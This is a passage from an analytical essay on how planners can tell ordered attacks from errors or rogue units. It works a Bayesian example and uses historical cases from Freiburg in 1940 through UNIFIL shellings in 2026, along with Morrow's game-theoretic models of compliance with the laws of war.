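| Collateral damage | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Staged incident | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The product for an ordered breach is 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16. The five products add up to 0.375, so the new probability of an ordered breach is 0.16 ÷ 0.375 = 0.43. The planner then repeats the calculation for the inquiry, using the new probabilities as his priors.

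The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. Repeated hits are eight times as likely under an ordered breach as under an error (0.8 against 0.1), so they raise the odds of an ordered breach against an error from 1:2 to 4:1. The inquiry is six times as likely under an error, which lowers the odds to 2:3. The hits are strong evidence that somebody aimed at the post, but they barely help establish whether he was ordered to, because the ratio between an ordered and an unauthorised breach is only 8:7. The inquiry is more useful for that question because it is five times as likely after an unauthorised breach as after an ordered one.

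The final estimates are a 59 per cent chance that somebody attacked the post on purpose and only a 14 per cent chance that the enemy's leaders ordered it. Asking only whether the attack was deliberate would mislead a planner who meant to punish the leaders.

The result also depends heavily on the priors. A trusting planner and a suspicious one could accept every likelihood in the table and still reach different conclusions, because they start from different views of the enemy.

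| | Trusting | Original | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior for an ordered breach | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Prior for error | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Prior for an unauthorised breach | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Prior for collateral damage | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Prior for a staged incident | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ordered breach, after the hits | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Ordered breach, after both items | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

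The suspicious planner still considers an ordered breach the most likely single explanation after the enemy has offered to pay. He has not misread the evidence. He may well be right if his prior comes from a long record of ordered breaches, but if it comes from dislike of the enemy, the calculation will only make that dislike look justified.

Multiplying likelihoods in this way assumes that the items of evidence are independent under each explanation, but they often aren't. Suppose the planner receives a second report of the repeated hits, doesn't notice that it relies on the first, and counts the hits twice. Before the inquiry, his probability for an ordered breach would then rise to 0.55 instead of 0.43, and his probability for error would fall to 0.02. Even a separate report would only make him surer that the hits happened, without adding evidence about why.

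The hits may also affect whether the enemy opens an inquiry. An enemy who ordered such a blatant attack knows that everyone will suspect him, and may open a sham inquiry for that reason. If the chance of an inquiry after an ordered attack is 0.4 instead of 0.1, the probability of an ordered breach ends at 0.39, and the offer of compensation barely changes the estimate.

These likelihoods are guesses, and a real planner's would be too, because nobody has a large record of breaches whose true causes are known. The planner can still try a range of figures and check whether the conclusion changes.

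### The tank rounds of 6 March

On 6 March tank fire hit UN position 5-66, near Qawzah, and injured five peacekeepers, one of them severely. UNIFIL did not name a culprit that day. Eleven days later an unnamed Western military source described the inquiry's initial conclusions to Reuters, whose report The Telegraph India carried. The source said that three 120-millimetre shells had hit the base directly within five minutes, which they took as a sign of repeated fire rather than a single stray round, and that all parties in the area knew the base's coordinates. In its published finding, the UN used fragments at the gate to identify the shell as an M339 tank round, but did not say how many hit.

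The source called Israel's involvement undeniable because an Israeli company makes the M339. Armies sell and lose ammunition, so the manufacturer alone doesn't establish who fired it, but Israel confirmed its involvement the next day. Its army said that Hezbollah had fired anti-tank missiles, wounding two Israeli soldiers, and that its troops had then fired on the peacekeepers, thinking the missiles had come from them. It apologised to the UN and to Ghana, whose soldiers held the base.

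The repeated fire and the known coordinates make a stray shell very unlikely, but they are compatible with Israel's account. A crew that believes it has found a missile team will keep firing at it, so all three shells could follow from one mistake. Coordinates prevent such a mistake only if they reach the crew and the crew checks them. UNIFIL sent Israel's army a list of all its positions on 6 March, the day of the shelling, possibly after the shells hit, though according to the source the army hardly needed a list to know where this base was.

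The likelihoods in the invented example fit such a case badly. They give repeated hits a probability of only 0.1 under error, which is reasonable for a stray shell but too low for a crew that aims carefully at the wrong people. If that probability is 0.4 instead, error and an ordered breach are equally likely after the hits, at 0.32 each. An inquiry and an offer of compensation would then raise the probability of error to 0.51 and lower that of an ordered breach to 0.09.

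Israel's apology deserves less weight than a prompt, unforced one. It came twelve days after the shelling and one day after the source spoke to Reuters, although the army said it had finished its investigation "in recent days". Independent evidence that Hezbollah fired from near the base would support Israel's account better than the apology does. The UN report describes the position as "caught in heavy fire", which is consistent with fighting nearby, but it mentions the Hezbollah attack only as Israel's claim.

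### The tank round of 29 March and the bomb of 30 March

On the night of 29 March a projectile exploded inside UN position 7-1, near Adchit al-Qusayr. It killed one Indonesian peacekeeper and fatally wounded another, who died on 24 April. The next morning a blast destroyed the lead vehicle of a convoy heading to the same post and killed two more Indonesians. Together, the two events might have suggested a single campaign against the post. UNIFIL (2026) said at first that it did not know where the projectile had come from, and it described the blast on the road as "of unknown origin".

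By 31 March the UN's peacekeeping chief had told the Security Council that initial findings on the convoy pointed to a roadside explosion (Massoud, 2026, *Roadside explosion in Lebanon killed UN peacekeepers, initial probe finds*). Technical experts were examining the physical evidence while other investigators studied the context and talked to the parties (United Nations, 2026, *Noon briefing of 1 April 2026*). On 7 April the UN announced that the two attacks had probably come from opposite sides. An Israeli Merkava tank had fired a 120-millimetre round at the post from the east, and Hezbollah had "most likely" placed the bomb on the road, according to The Straits Times' *UN probe blames Israeli fire, Hezbollah IED for peacekeeper deaths in Lebanon*.

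The impact site and the fragments showed that the weapon was a tank round and which direction it came from, but they could not show what the crew thought it was shooting at. The evidence for a deliberate attack is weaker than on 6 March in that the UN described one projectile rather than a series, and the crew fired it at night. It is stronger in that UNIFIL had by then sent its coordinates twice, on 6 and 22 March. Israel's army had also said on 18 March that it had circulated the lessons of the first shelling among its troops to prevent a repeat, and eleven days later a tank hit another UN post. Either the lessons did not reach this crew or they did not change what it did.

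Israel's conduct afterwards differed too. The Secretary-General reported on 9 July that Israel had yet to confirm that it had opened an investigation. That is less reassuring than the apology of 18 March, and it should make a planner think a deliberate attack a little more likely. The change should be small because this shell killed two people and the UN had said that the incident could amount to a war crime, which might be reason enough for a government to keep quiet about a blunder. The best evidence of what the crew believed would be its radio traffic and testimony, which Israel controls.

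For the bomb, the investigators had the explosion site, the wrecked vehicle and a second device they found nearby the same day. This evidence showed that the vehicle had set off a tripwire. The UN inferred Hezbollah's part from the location, the type of explosion and "the current context". That inference is much less direct than linking a tank shell to an army with tanks. It relies on base rates, because Hezbollah was the group most likely to be laying bombs on that road in that month.

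A tripwire also goes off whether the vehicle that hits it is UN or Israeli. Whoever laid it may have hoped to catch Israeli troops, who were advancing in the same sector, or may have known that peacekeepers used the road between their two posts. A record of who else drove along the road that week would help to decide between these explanations. After the blast, Lebanon confirmed that it had opened an investigation. The Lebanese government did not control Hezbollah, whose military activities it had banned on 2 March, so the investigation is not evidence of Hezbollah's good faith or of what its leaders had ordered.

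## What happened when errors and stray fire crossed a limit?

UN investigators in Lebanon took days or weeks to work out whose weapon had hit a post. Governments that believe an enemy has bombed one of their towns seldom wait that long. In May 1940, the German government blamed its enemies for bombs that its own aircraft had dropped.

### Freiburg, 10 May 1940

Britain, France and Germany promised in September 1939 not to bomb civilians, provided their opponents did the same. Germany broke that limit in Poland, but in western Europe the three air forces largely kept to it for eight months. On 10 May 1940, the day Germany invaded France and the Low Countries, three German bombers set out to attack an airfield near Dijon in eastern France. They lost their way in cloud, mistook the German city of Freiburg for a French target and bombed it, killing 57 people.

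German newspapers and radio blamed enemy aircraft. The government threatened to send five times as many aircraft against a British or French town in response to any further planned raid on German civilians. German investigators soon learned the truth from bomb fragments, but the propaganda continued for years. The historian Anton Hoch published a full account in 1956.

The British and French governments knew they had not bombed Freiburg, so the false accusation and the threat that came with it could easily have looked to them like an excuse to raid London or Paris. The same day, Britain announced that it reserved the right to take whatever action it thought appropriate if Germany bombed civilians. But Germany had just invaded three neutral countries, which was reason enough for the warning, and it is hard to trace any later raid to Freiburg.

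### Did a navigational error cause the Blitz?

In the popular story, a second German error changed the course of the war. On the night of 24 August 1940, crews looking for oil tanks and aircraft factories east of London got lost and bombed the city, which Hitler had forbidden them to attack without his permission. Britain thought the attack was deliberate and raided Berlin the next night. Hitler was furious and turned his bombers from British airfields to London on 7 September, starting the Blitz, the eight-month bombing of British cities that killed more than 40,000 people.

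The dates in this account are right, but it starts too late. British bombers attacked roads and railways at Mönchengladbach, in western Germany, on the night of 11 May. On 15 May, the day after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, the British War Cabinet allowed attacks on oil plants and railways in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. British crews flew over Germany regularly from then on. In a speech on 4 September, Hitler said he had put up with British night raids for three months. He was trying to look patient, but he was complaining about a whole summer of raids, not only those on Berlin.

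German bombs had also hit London's outskirts before 24 August. They killed more than 60 people at and around Croydon airfield on 15 August and fell on Wimbledon the next day. In July, Churchill had already told his air minister that if the Germans bombed the centre of government, Britain should be able to "return the compliment" on Berlin the following day. He could therefore use the bombs of 24 August as the occasion for a raid on Berlin whether or not he believed they were deliberate.

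Historians and political scientists disagree about what drove the escalation. In *Deterrence before Hiroshima* (1966), George Quester treated the restraint of the war's first year as a tacit bargain. He pointed out that Britain could gain from ending it, because German bombers over London were not bombing fighter airfields. Jeffrey Legro argued in the 1990s that an accident leads to escalation when the armed service involved already favours the kind of fighting that follows. The Royal Air Force had believed in bombing an enemy's homeland for twenty years, so Britain was quick to do it once the limit weakened.

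Legro compared bombing with poison gas, which neither side's army much wanted to use. The limit on gas survived a serious accident. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship in the Italian port of Bari, releasing mustard gas from its secret cargo among Allied sailors. Morrow writes in *Order within Anarchy* that General Dwight Eisenhower tried to keep the accident quiet, and no gas war followed. But Morrow disputes Legro's account of the bombing of civilians, noting that Germany was willing to bomb them too.

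Richard Overy's *The Bombing War* (2013) places the attack on London within the German plan to invade England. German air commanders believed Britain was running out of fighters. They expected an assault on the capital to draw out the last of them and spread disorder before the landing. In Overy's account, revenge was mainly Hitler's public justification for the attack.

Overy's explanation fits the scale and length of the Blitz better than anger over Berlin does. The first British raid on Berlin slightly injured two people and dropped most of its bombs outside the city, though later raids that month killed civilians. Hitler kept his ban on bombing London until after those raids, so retaliation may have affected when he lifted it. But German commanders would still have had their reasons to bomb London in September even if the lost crews had found the oil tanks they were looking for on 24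 August.

### Why raids on military targets looked like attacks on cities

Both air forces turned to night bombing because fighters shot down too many of their bombers by day. Their orders generally named factories, docks, railways and oil plants, and in 1940 either government could describe the civilian dead as collateral damage. The people being bombed could not tell these raids from attacks on the city itself.

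The Butt Report, a British inquiry of 1941, compared photographs taken during bombing raids with the crews' own reports. Of the crews who believed they had attacked their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, the figure was about one in ten.

A circle with a radius of five miles covers about 79 square miles. Suppose that a factory takes up a quarter of a square mile at its centre, and that 1,000 bombs fall evenly across the circle. About three will hit the factory, and the rest will hit whatever else is there, which in an industrial city is mostly streets and houses. If the crews had orders to bomb the city centre instead, and missed by as much, they would leave almost the same pattern of craters. The pattern is therefore about equally likely under either order, and a planner can learn hardly anything from it about which one the enemy gave.

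Morrow treats inaccurate bombing as noise, but unlike the rare slips in the prisoner's dilemma, it occurred on nearly every raid and always looked like a breach. A government could also see what its own bombers were doing. Once it knew that nearly all their bombs would miss the factory and land on homes, and sent them again the next night, it had accepted civilian deaths even if it did not seek them. The enemy could correctly infer that the other side no longer cared enough about the limit to stop, though not that it had ordered civilians killed. By February 1942 Britain had given up the distinction between accepting civilian deaths and seeking them, and was directing its bombers at the morale of German civilians.

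### Antung, August 1950

During the Korean War, American pilots had strict orders not to cross into China or the Soviet Union. On 28 August 1950, China complained that they had done so the day before. It called the flights an attempt to extend the war and asked the UN Security Council to secure the withdrawal of all American forces from Korea, according to the Council's *Report of the Security Council to the General Assembly* (1951).

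In a cable that the UN Security Council published, the Chinese foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, reported five intrusions between 10.04 am and 4.40 pm. Two were reconnaissance flights by B-29 bombers. In two others, fighters machine-gunned railway buildings and locomotives near the town of Linjiang. In the last, two P-51 fighters strafed the airfield at Antung, just across the Yalu from Korea, for two minutes, killing three workers and wounding 19.

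The American delegate to the UN, Warren Austin, first replied in a letter of 29 August that the orders forbade such flights, that there was no evidence anyone had disobeyed them, and that the United States would welcome an investigation on the spot (Austin, 1950). Two days later he told the Security Council that one aircraft of the 67th Fighter-Bomber Squadron might have mistakenly strafed an airstrip about five miles inside China. He offered to pay whatever damages a UN commission thought fair and promised to discipline any pilot who had crossed the border, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *U.S. Admits Plane, By Mistake, May Have Strafed Chinese Airfield* (1950). He also asked the Council to put the complaint on its agenda, which a government hiding an attack it had ordered would probably have avoided.

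The Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, warned that such attacks "could develop into a general war". In September he vetoed the American proposal for a commission, so the UN never inspected the airfield or set the damages.

Austin had admitted to an incident involving one aircraft and one airstrip, but Zhou had listed attacks in several places, so Austin's apology did little to answer the complaint. China reported another deadly intrusion on 29 August. In the UN Security Council's *Cablegrama del 18 de octubre de 1950, dirigido al Secretario General* (1950), Zhou described further flights over China on 13 and 14 October and said they proved the United States was actively extending the war.

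Chinese troops crossed the Yalu into Korea the next day, but the timing alone does not show that the Antung incident caused the escalation. China decided to intervene as American forces advanced through North Korea towards its border. Schelling's explanation, that China needed to stop that advance, would hold even if no American pilot had ever strayed. China did not answer Antung with an air raid on an American base, but its air force was small and new, so this restraint is weak evidence of whether it believed the apology.

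### Sukhaya Rechka, October 1950

On 8 October 1950 two American F-80 jets attacked an airfield at Sukhaya Rechka, on the Soviet coast near Vladivostok, about 100 kilometres beyond the Korean border. In a protest note, printed in the Otago Daily Times' *Russian Note of Protest* (1950), the Soviet government called the attack a provocation and reported damage to property but no casualties. It demanded that the United States punish those responsible and prevent a repeat. The senior American diplomat in Moscow, Walworth Barbour, refused to accept the note because the aircraft served under the UN.

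American officials at first denied the attack. In a telegram to Washington, *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Barbour) to the Secretary of State*, Barbour (1950) noticed a pattern in recent Soviet protests and suspected that Moscow was building a record for propaganda, whether or not the latest charge was true. He still urged his government to continue its inquiry and publish the findings. This was sensible advice, because a government can use a real attack for propaganda as easily as an invented one.

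On 19 October, the United States admitted the attack. In a note that the UN Security Council also published, it blamed a navigational error and the pilots' poor judgement in attacking without first identifying the target. The air force had removed the commander of their group and begun disciplinary action against both men. The government expressed regret and offered to pay for the damage. One of the pilots, Alton Quanbeck, wrote decades later that they had thought they were attacking a North Korean airfield.

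The removal of a commander was fairly strong evidence that Washington had not wanted the attack. But the Soviet Union had shown restraint before it heard any of this. The political scientist Alexander George examined the incident in a secret study for the US Air Force, *Case Studies of Actual and Alleged Overflights, 1930-1953* (George, 1955). He found no sign that Soviet forces had fired on the two jets or chased them, although about twenty fighters stood on the airfield and the Americans made three strafing runs. According to the Soviet note, the jets had come in very low, which would help to excuse the air defences, but an American military memorandum that George used contradicted this. George thought the defenders might have had orders to ignore isolated American intrusions.

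The Soviet government also reacted mildly afterwards. Its note threatened no reprisal. State radio broadcast the text 27 times without commentary, and Moscow neither took the matter to the UN nor answered the American offer to pay. The North Korean army was collapsing, and George believed the reaction was mild because Soviet leaders wanted to avoid anything that might draw them openly into the fighting. Soviet newspapers that week carried quotations from Lenin and Stalin about peaceful cooperation with the capitalist world.

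Stalin was willing to see the war grow as long as the Soviet Union did not fight in it openly. Russian archives later showed that he urged Mao Zedong on 7 October, the day before the attack, to send five or six divisions to Korea, even at the risk of a world war (The Moscow Times, *Archives Show Stalin Urged Mao to Risk World War*). By early November, MiG-15 jets were flying combat missions from bases in Manchuria, according to a Soviet document published by the Wilson Center (1950). An air battle over a strafed airfield would have put Soviet and American forces in direct, public conflict for very little gain.

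### The truce deadline of 24 June 2025

The truce between Israel and Iran held through its first morning, although the two governments never agreed about what had happened. Israel said Iran launched one missile at 7.06, six minutes after the deadline, and two more at 10.25, according to a statement quoted in TWZ's *Turbulent Start To Iran-Israel Ceasefire But It’s Holding, At Least For Now* (2025). Iran denied firing any. Trump suggested that Iran might have fired by mistake, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fragile ceasefire appears to hold between Iran and Israel* (2025).

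The launches could have been a mistake. Both sides had attacked until the last minutes before the deadline, when an Iranian barrage killed four people in Beersheba. The terms were also unclear. Trump had announced a process that would take effect in phases over 24 hours, and Iran had not formally accepted it when the missiles flew, though its state television said that Tehran had "imposed" a ceasefire (Leff, 2025, *Trump is ‘not happy’ with Israel*). At 7.06, at least, a missile crew could have been unsure when to stop, or whether to stop at all. Neither government published evidence that day showing who had ordered the launches, or whether anyone had.

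Israel's leaders did not publicly consider the possibility of an accident. Defence Minister Israel Katz spoke of a "blatant violation" and ordered intense strikes on Tehran. Trump then phoned Netanyahu and asked him not to attack. Netanyahu answered that he could not cancel the operation but would reduce it to a single target, according to an Israeli official whose account Axios reported and TWZ repeated. The target was the radar near Tehran. No new evidence about the missiles had appeared in the meantime, so American pressure explains the smaller strike.

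Trump announced online that Israel would not attack and that its aircraft were turning back, although an Israeli official said Trump already knew the strike would go ahead. Katz later told the US defence secretary that Israel would respect the truce as long as Iran did. Iran's denial may have helped the truce survive. If Iran had claimed responsibility for the missiles, Israel would have had to treat them as an open rejection of the truce, and Iran would have found it harder to stop without seeming to back down.

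### Misgav Am, 22 March 2026

On 22 March 2026, three weeks into a renewed war between Israel and Hezbollah, shells hit Misgav Am, an Israeli kibbutz on the Lebanese border. They set two cars on fire and killed Ofer Moskovitz, who managed the kibbutz's avocado orchards. Apart from each side's legal duty to spare civilians, few mutual limits remained for an attack to break, and it would be hard to identify any Israeli strike as retaliation for this death. But the case is a good test of attribution because both sides at first made the same mistake about who was responsible.

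Israel's army said that a projectile from Lebanon had hit the cars, and Hezbollah initially claimed responsibility, according to Ynet's *IDF probe finds serious operational failures in strike that killed farmer*. The next day the army announced that its own artillery had fired the shells. The gunners were supporting Israeli troops in southern Lebanon, but five of their rounds landed on the Misgav Am ridge.

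Hezbollah's claim of responsibility added little to the Israeli report that a missile from Lebanon had struck, although a planner would normally treat an enemy's claim as close to proof. Hezbollah may have fired towards the area that day and assumed that it had scored a hit, or it may simply have wanted the credit. No siren had sounded before the strike, which hinted that the report was wrong. It was only a hint because some weapons, such as anti-tank missiles, fly too low and too briefly to set off a warning.

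The five shells also weaken the rule that repeated hits point to an aimed attack. In the Misgav Am case, the army said the guns had fired at the wrong angle. Such an error moves the whole salvo, so the shells land close together in the wrong place. Two of the five hit the same house. Investigators who found a similar cluster on the enemy's side of a border could easily take it for a deliberate attack.

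The head of Israel's Northern Command said the gunners had broken procedure. Six days later the army reported that it had found no negligence and blamed the error on several operational factors and poor firing conditions, according to Reuters' *Israeli military finds no negligence in killing of farmer near Lebanon border*. It also tightened its rules for firing over civilian communities. The admission that Israeli shells killed Moskovitz is easy to believe because it embarrassed the army, but an outsider should want to see the evidence for the finding of no negligence, since that finding suited the army.

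As at Freiburg, the government whose people died held the records of the guns or aircraft that killed them. Germany hid what it learned, while Israel published its findings within a day. A government can therefore prevent some misattributions without the enemy's help by checking where its own forces were firing before it accuses anyone.

### What separated the contained cases from the others

Only one of these errors was followed at once by a reply of the same kind.

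| Incident | Did the side responsible admit it? | Did similar attacks continue? | How did the other side reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freiburg | No, it blamed the enemy | Yes, British raids on Germany began the next night | No reply, since the enemy had done nothing |
| London, 24 August 1940 | No | Yes, on both sides | Raid on Berlin the next night |
| Antung | In part, after four days | Yes, according to China | Complaints to the UN |
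| Sukhaya Rechka | Yes, after 11 days | No | A protest note |
| Missiles of 24 June 2025 | No, Iran denied firing | Not that day | Iran's enemy destroyed one radar |
| Misgav Am | Yes, the next day | The war was already under way | None that stands out |

Restraint did not always depend on an admission of error. The United States admitted both of its errors in 1950, and neither led to a reprisal, but the Soviet Union held back at Sukhaya Rechka for 11 days before it received an admission. Iran admitted nothing, and its truce survived. An admission may make it easier for a government to keep holding back, but it cannot explain why the Soviet Union held back in the first place.

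Repetition seems at least as important. London was the only case in which the stray bombs fell amid a long series of raids by both sides, and one more accident there was unlikely to change either side's view of the other. The Soviet Union could treat Sukhaya Rechka as a single event. The side that suffered the attack also needs a reason to keep the limit. Stalin wanted to stay out of open war in October 1950, and Trump was pressing Israel to keep the truce in June 2025. Churchill had much less to lose in August 1940, because he expected Germany to try to invade within weeks.

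A deliberate attack can also go without a military reply. In April 1950, six months before Sukhaya Rechka, Soviet fighters shot down an unarmed US Navy reconnaissance plane over the Baltic, apparently killing everyone aboard. George judged that the attack was policy, not an accident. The Soviets protested that the plane was an armed B-29 that had fired first. The United States sent notes, called off its search after about a week and stopped such flights over the Baltic for 21 months. George called the outcome an important Cold War defeat. If an ordered attack and a mistake can both end in diplomatic notes, the absence of escalation is poor evidence that the victim correctly identified a mistake or that its restraint was wise.

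Six incidents are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most, because admission, repetition, the amount of damage, outside pressure and the victim's own wish for peace all varied from case to case, and some of them varied together. The two Korean cases are barely separate because they involved the same air force in the same war, and American diplomats handled both in much the same way. The outcomes also depend on what counts as containment, since China did not retaliate for the strafing of Antung, but China and the United States were fighting each other two months later.

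The cases that writers choose are also unrepresentative. Writers remember accidents that nearly led to disaster, such as the two U-2 incidents of 27 October 1962, or that caused public disputes, such as those at Kaesong during the Korean truce talks. They seldom hear about a stray shell that a local commander ignored. They may also misclassify an accident if nobody ever exposed it as one. The bombing of Freiburg might still appear in histories of the war as an Allied raid if investigators had not recognised the bombs and a historian had not later published the evidence.

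## How can a planner tell a rogue unit from an ordered attack?

The American pilots at Sukhaya Rechka did not know where they were. A soldier who deliberately attacks without his government's permission is a harder case, because his shells leave the same traces as an ordered attack. A planner has to find out who could have broken the limit without permission, what those people wanted, and how much control their leaders had over them.

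### Governments, soldiers and discipline

James Morrow addresses this difficulty in draft chapters on the laws of war, printed in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), the papers of a law seminar at New York University. His theory describes three contests that go on at the same time. Governments decide whether to break a rule to gain an advantage in the war, soldiers from opposite sides decide whether to break it when they meet, and each army decides how strictly to police its own soldiers. A treaty between governments will not protect prisoners if the soldiers at the front are too frightened to take any.

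In Morrow's model of the contest between governments, a government that gains from violations orders all its soldiers to commit them from the first day, because waiting only delays the benefit. A government that held back at the start is most tempted when it is close to victory, since an enemy about to surrender can hardly retaliate. By this logic, a few scattered violations in the middle of an undecided war look more like indiscipline than policy. But Iraq's gas attacks on Iran, one of Morrow's own examples of a deliberate violation, fit this timing badly. Outside experts first documented them in March 1984, when Iraq's position was weakening. The model also leaves out single attacks that governments order as tests or warnings.

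Among soldiers, fear can do the work of an order. Morrow (2009), in *Modeling Minutia*, pairs soldiers from the two armies at random. A soldier gains T if he violates the rule against an enemy who honours it, minus a personal reluctance that varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the army. He gets V, a negative number, if he honours the rule and the enemy doesn't. If both violate it, each loses 1. When a share *x* of each army violates the rule and every soldier expects this, *x* must satisfy

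*x*² − (T + V + 2)*x* + T = 0.

Suppose T is 0.1 and V is −1.2. One soldier in ten would then violate the rule even against an enemy who never did. The equation has two solutions, at which 13 per cent or 77 per cent of soldiers violate the rule. In a third stable pattern, everyone violates it, because nobody wants to be the only one holding back. If V worsens to −1.5, the two solutions disappear and only universal violation remains.

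The same army under the same orders could therefore commit a few violations or many, depending on what its soldiers expect of the enemy. Morrow gives the example of American troops in the Pacific in the Second World War, who stopped taking Japanese prisoners after some Japanese soldiers had used white flags to lure them into the open. A planner who took a large number of killings as proof of an order could easily be wrong in such a case.

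In Morrow's model of discipline, a government may want its soldiers to keep a limit and still let them break it. Monitoring soldiers takes resources, and the government loses the use of every soldier it punishes. It either monitors them closely enough to deter all violations or doesn't monitor them at all, depending on whether monitoring takes more resources than the average for such rules. The absence of trials therefore shows that the government did not care enough to enforce discipline, but it doesn't show that the government ordered the attack.

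### How much room individuals have

Morrow and his assistant Hyeran Jo also collected data on how well armies kept the rules. For wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991, they scored each state's conduct toward each enemy on nine issues, such as prisoners, civilians, ceasefires and poison gas. They rated how serious and frequent the violations were and how clearly they broke the law. A separate five-point scale recorded the role of central authorities, from no violations, through cases in which leaders punished the offenders, to cases with positive evidence that the state intended the violations.

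The researchers had evidence for 947 cases. Compliance was full in 41 per cent, high in 32 per cent and low in 21 per cent, and in the other 6 per cent the state more or less ignored the rule. Armies did worst on the treatment of civilians and best on chemical and biological weapons. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian, but hardly any can get poison gas. Morrow, in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, reports that this pattern holds across the whole ranking of issues, with lower compliance where individuals have more scope to commit violations.

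A planner can use this ranking to set a starting estimate. The prior probability that a breach was unauthorised should be fairly high if thousands of soldiers could have committed it on their own, and low if the weapon needed a general's permission.

The data can't show that undisciplined soldiers cause the difference, though. Governments also have more reasons to harm civilians than to use gas, for instance when they besiege a city or drive out a population. The scores cover each side's conduct over a whole war, so they don't show who started each violation. Where the sources said nothing about how an army treated civilians or prisoners, the researchers assumed a few killings against state policy. That is a sensible guess, and they left it out of the 947 cases, but wherever they use it, the indiscipline in the data is assumed, not observed.

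According to IILJ, the two enemies' compliance differed by no more than one step on a four-step scale in over 90 per cent of the paired cases. Both governments retaliating against each other and frightened soldiers copying the enemy in front of them would produce this pattern.

### Unwilling or unable?

Some people, whom political scientists call spoilers, break a limit because they want to destroy it. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter explained in *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002) how a small group of spoilers can end an agreement that the leaders on both sides want. Sincere leaders would try to stop the extremists and sometimes fail, while insincere leaders would not try. The victim's government does not know which kind it is dealing with, so each attack makes it ask whether the other side's leaders were unable or unwilling to stop the extremists.

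The answer depends on how strong the victim believes the other side's leaders to be. Suppose a government initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the other side's leader is sincere. If it believes he is strong, it might expect attacks to get through 20 per cent of the time when he tries to stop them and 80 per cent when he doesn't. One attack then cuts the probability that he is sincere to 20 per cent. If it believes he is weak, and expects attacks to get through 70 per cent of the time when he tries and 90 per cent when he doesn't, the probability falls only to 44 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Kydd and Walter also conclude that spoilers do the most damage when the victim thinks the other side's moderates could have stopped them.

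They applied the argument to the Israeli-Palestinian peace process of the 1990s. Hamas, a Palestinian Islamist group that opposed the process, killed dozens of Israelis in bombings in February and March 1996. In May, Israeli voters narrowly elected Benjamin Netanyahu, who had opposed the agreements with the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, over Prime Minister Shimon Peres, who had helped negotiate them.

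To persuade others that he did not want an attack, a leader must therefore convince them that he could not have prevented it. Few leaders like to admit this, because admitting it encourages rivals at home and enemies abroad to test them.

### Two spy planes, 27 October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, American U-2 spy planes photographed the nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union had secretly sent to Cuba. Soviet anti-aircraft batteries on the island had not fired on these flights. On the morning of 27 October 1962, one of the batteries shot down a U-2 over eastern Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

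Two Soviet generals in Cuba, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, gave the order to fire on the plane without authorisation from Moscow. They expected an American attack at any hour and feared that the plane's photographs would help it succeed. Cuban gunners had begun firing at low-flying American aircraft that morning on Fidel Castro's orders. Before giving their own order, Grechko and Garbuz tried to reach their commander, General Issa Pliyev, but could not find him.

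President John Kennedy's advisers discussed the loss that afternoon without knowing any of this. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had sent a conciliatory letter the night before and broadcast tougher demands that morning, and now a Soviet missile had killed an American. Kennedy called it an escalation. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, agreed but said he did not know how to interpret it. U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department argued that an undisciplined Cuban gun crew might fire on its own, but a Soviet crew at a missile site would not fire by accident.

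Johnson reasoned that few people could fire such a missile, so somebody senior had probably approved it. His reasoning was good, and it resembles the inference from Morrow's ranking. Senior officers had approved the firing, but they were in Cuba, not Moscow.

Earlier that week Kennedy's advisers had agreed that the United States should destroy any battery that shot down a U-2. Several of them now wanted to strike the next morning. Kennedy postponed the attack because he was about to send Khrushchev an offer and did not want to bomb Soviet soldiers before he had an answer, not because he had concluded that Moscow was innocent. According to his brother Robert's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, he worried less about the first step in an escalation than about the fourth or fifth. That evening Robert Kennedy warned the Soviet ambassador that American planes would fire back if attacked again, and privately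 promised that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey.

Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. His defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told the commanders there that they had acted too hastily. Yet Khrushchev, writing to Castro that day, treated the shooting as the work of the Cubans. Kennedy had lost very little by waiting, because he could still have bombed the battery a day later. He would have had less reason to wait if the missile had been the start of a general attack on American forces.

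The Soviet government faced the same puzzle that day. Captain Charles Maultsby had taken off from Alaska in another U-2 to sample the air near the North Pole for signs of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and he strayed over the Chukotka peninsula in the far east of the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear-armed missiles took off from Alaska to protect him. Nobody fired, and he glided back to Alaska almost out of fuel.

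Kennedy reportedly responded that there was always some son of a bitch who didn't get the word. Khrushchev complained in his letter of 28 October that the Soviet Union could easily have taken the intruder for a nuclear bomber, and Kennedy expressed regret. A single aircraft that drops nothing and flies away suggests an error, but a last reconnaissance flight before an attack would look the same. Maultsby's flight also showed Kennedy how little he controlled his own forces, a few hours before he had to judge Khrushchev's forces. It may have made him more patient, though nothing he said at the meeting proves it.

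### A sincere denial that was false

Governments sometimes deny an attack because their own soldiers have lied to them. On 2 June 1967, during the Vietnam War, two American F-105 fighter-bombers attacked targets near the North Vietnamese port of Cam Pha. One strafed the *Turkestan*, a Soviet merchant ship, killing a sailor. The United States had ordered its pilots to avoid such ships because it did not want to bring the Soviet Union into the war.

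The pilots confessed to Colonel Jack Broughton, the deputy commander of their wing, who destroyed the film from their gun cameras to protect them. When Moscow protested, the American government, in good faith, denied that its aircraft had hit the ship and suggested that North Vietnamese anti-aircraft fire had caused the damage. The air force then investigated and uncovered the truth, and later that month Washington admitted that its aircraft had probably hit the *Turkestan*. A court martial convicted Broughton for destroying the film.

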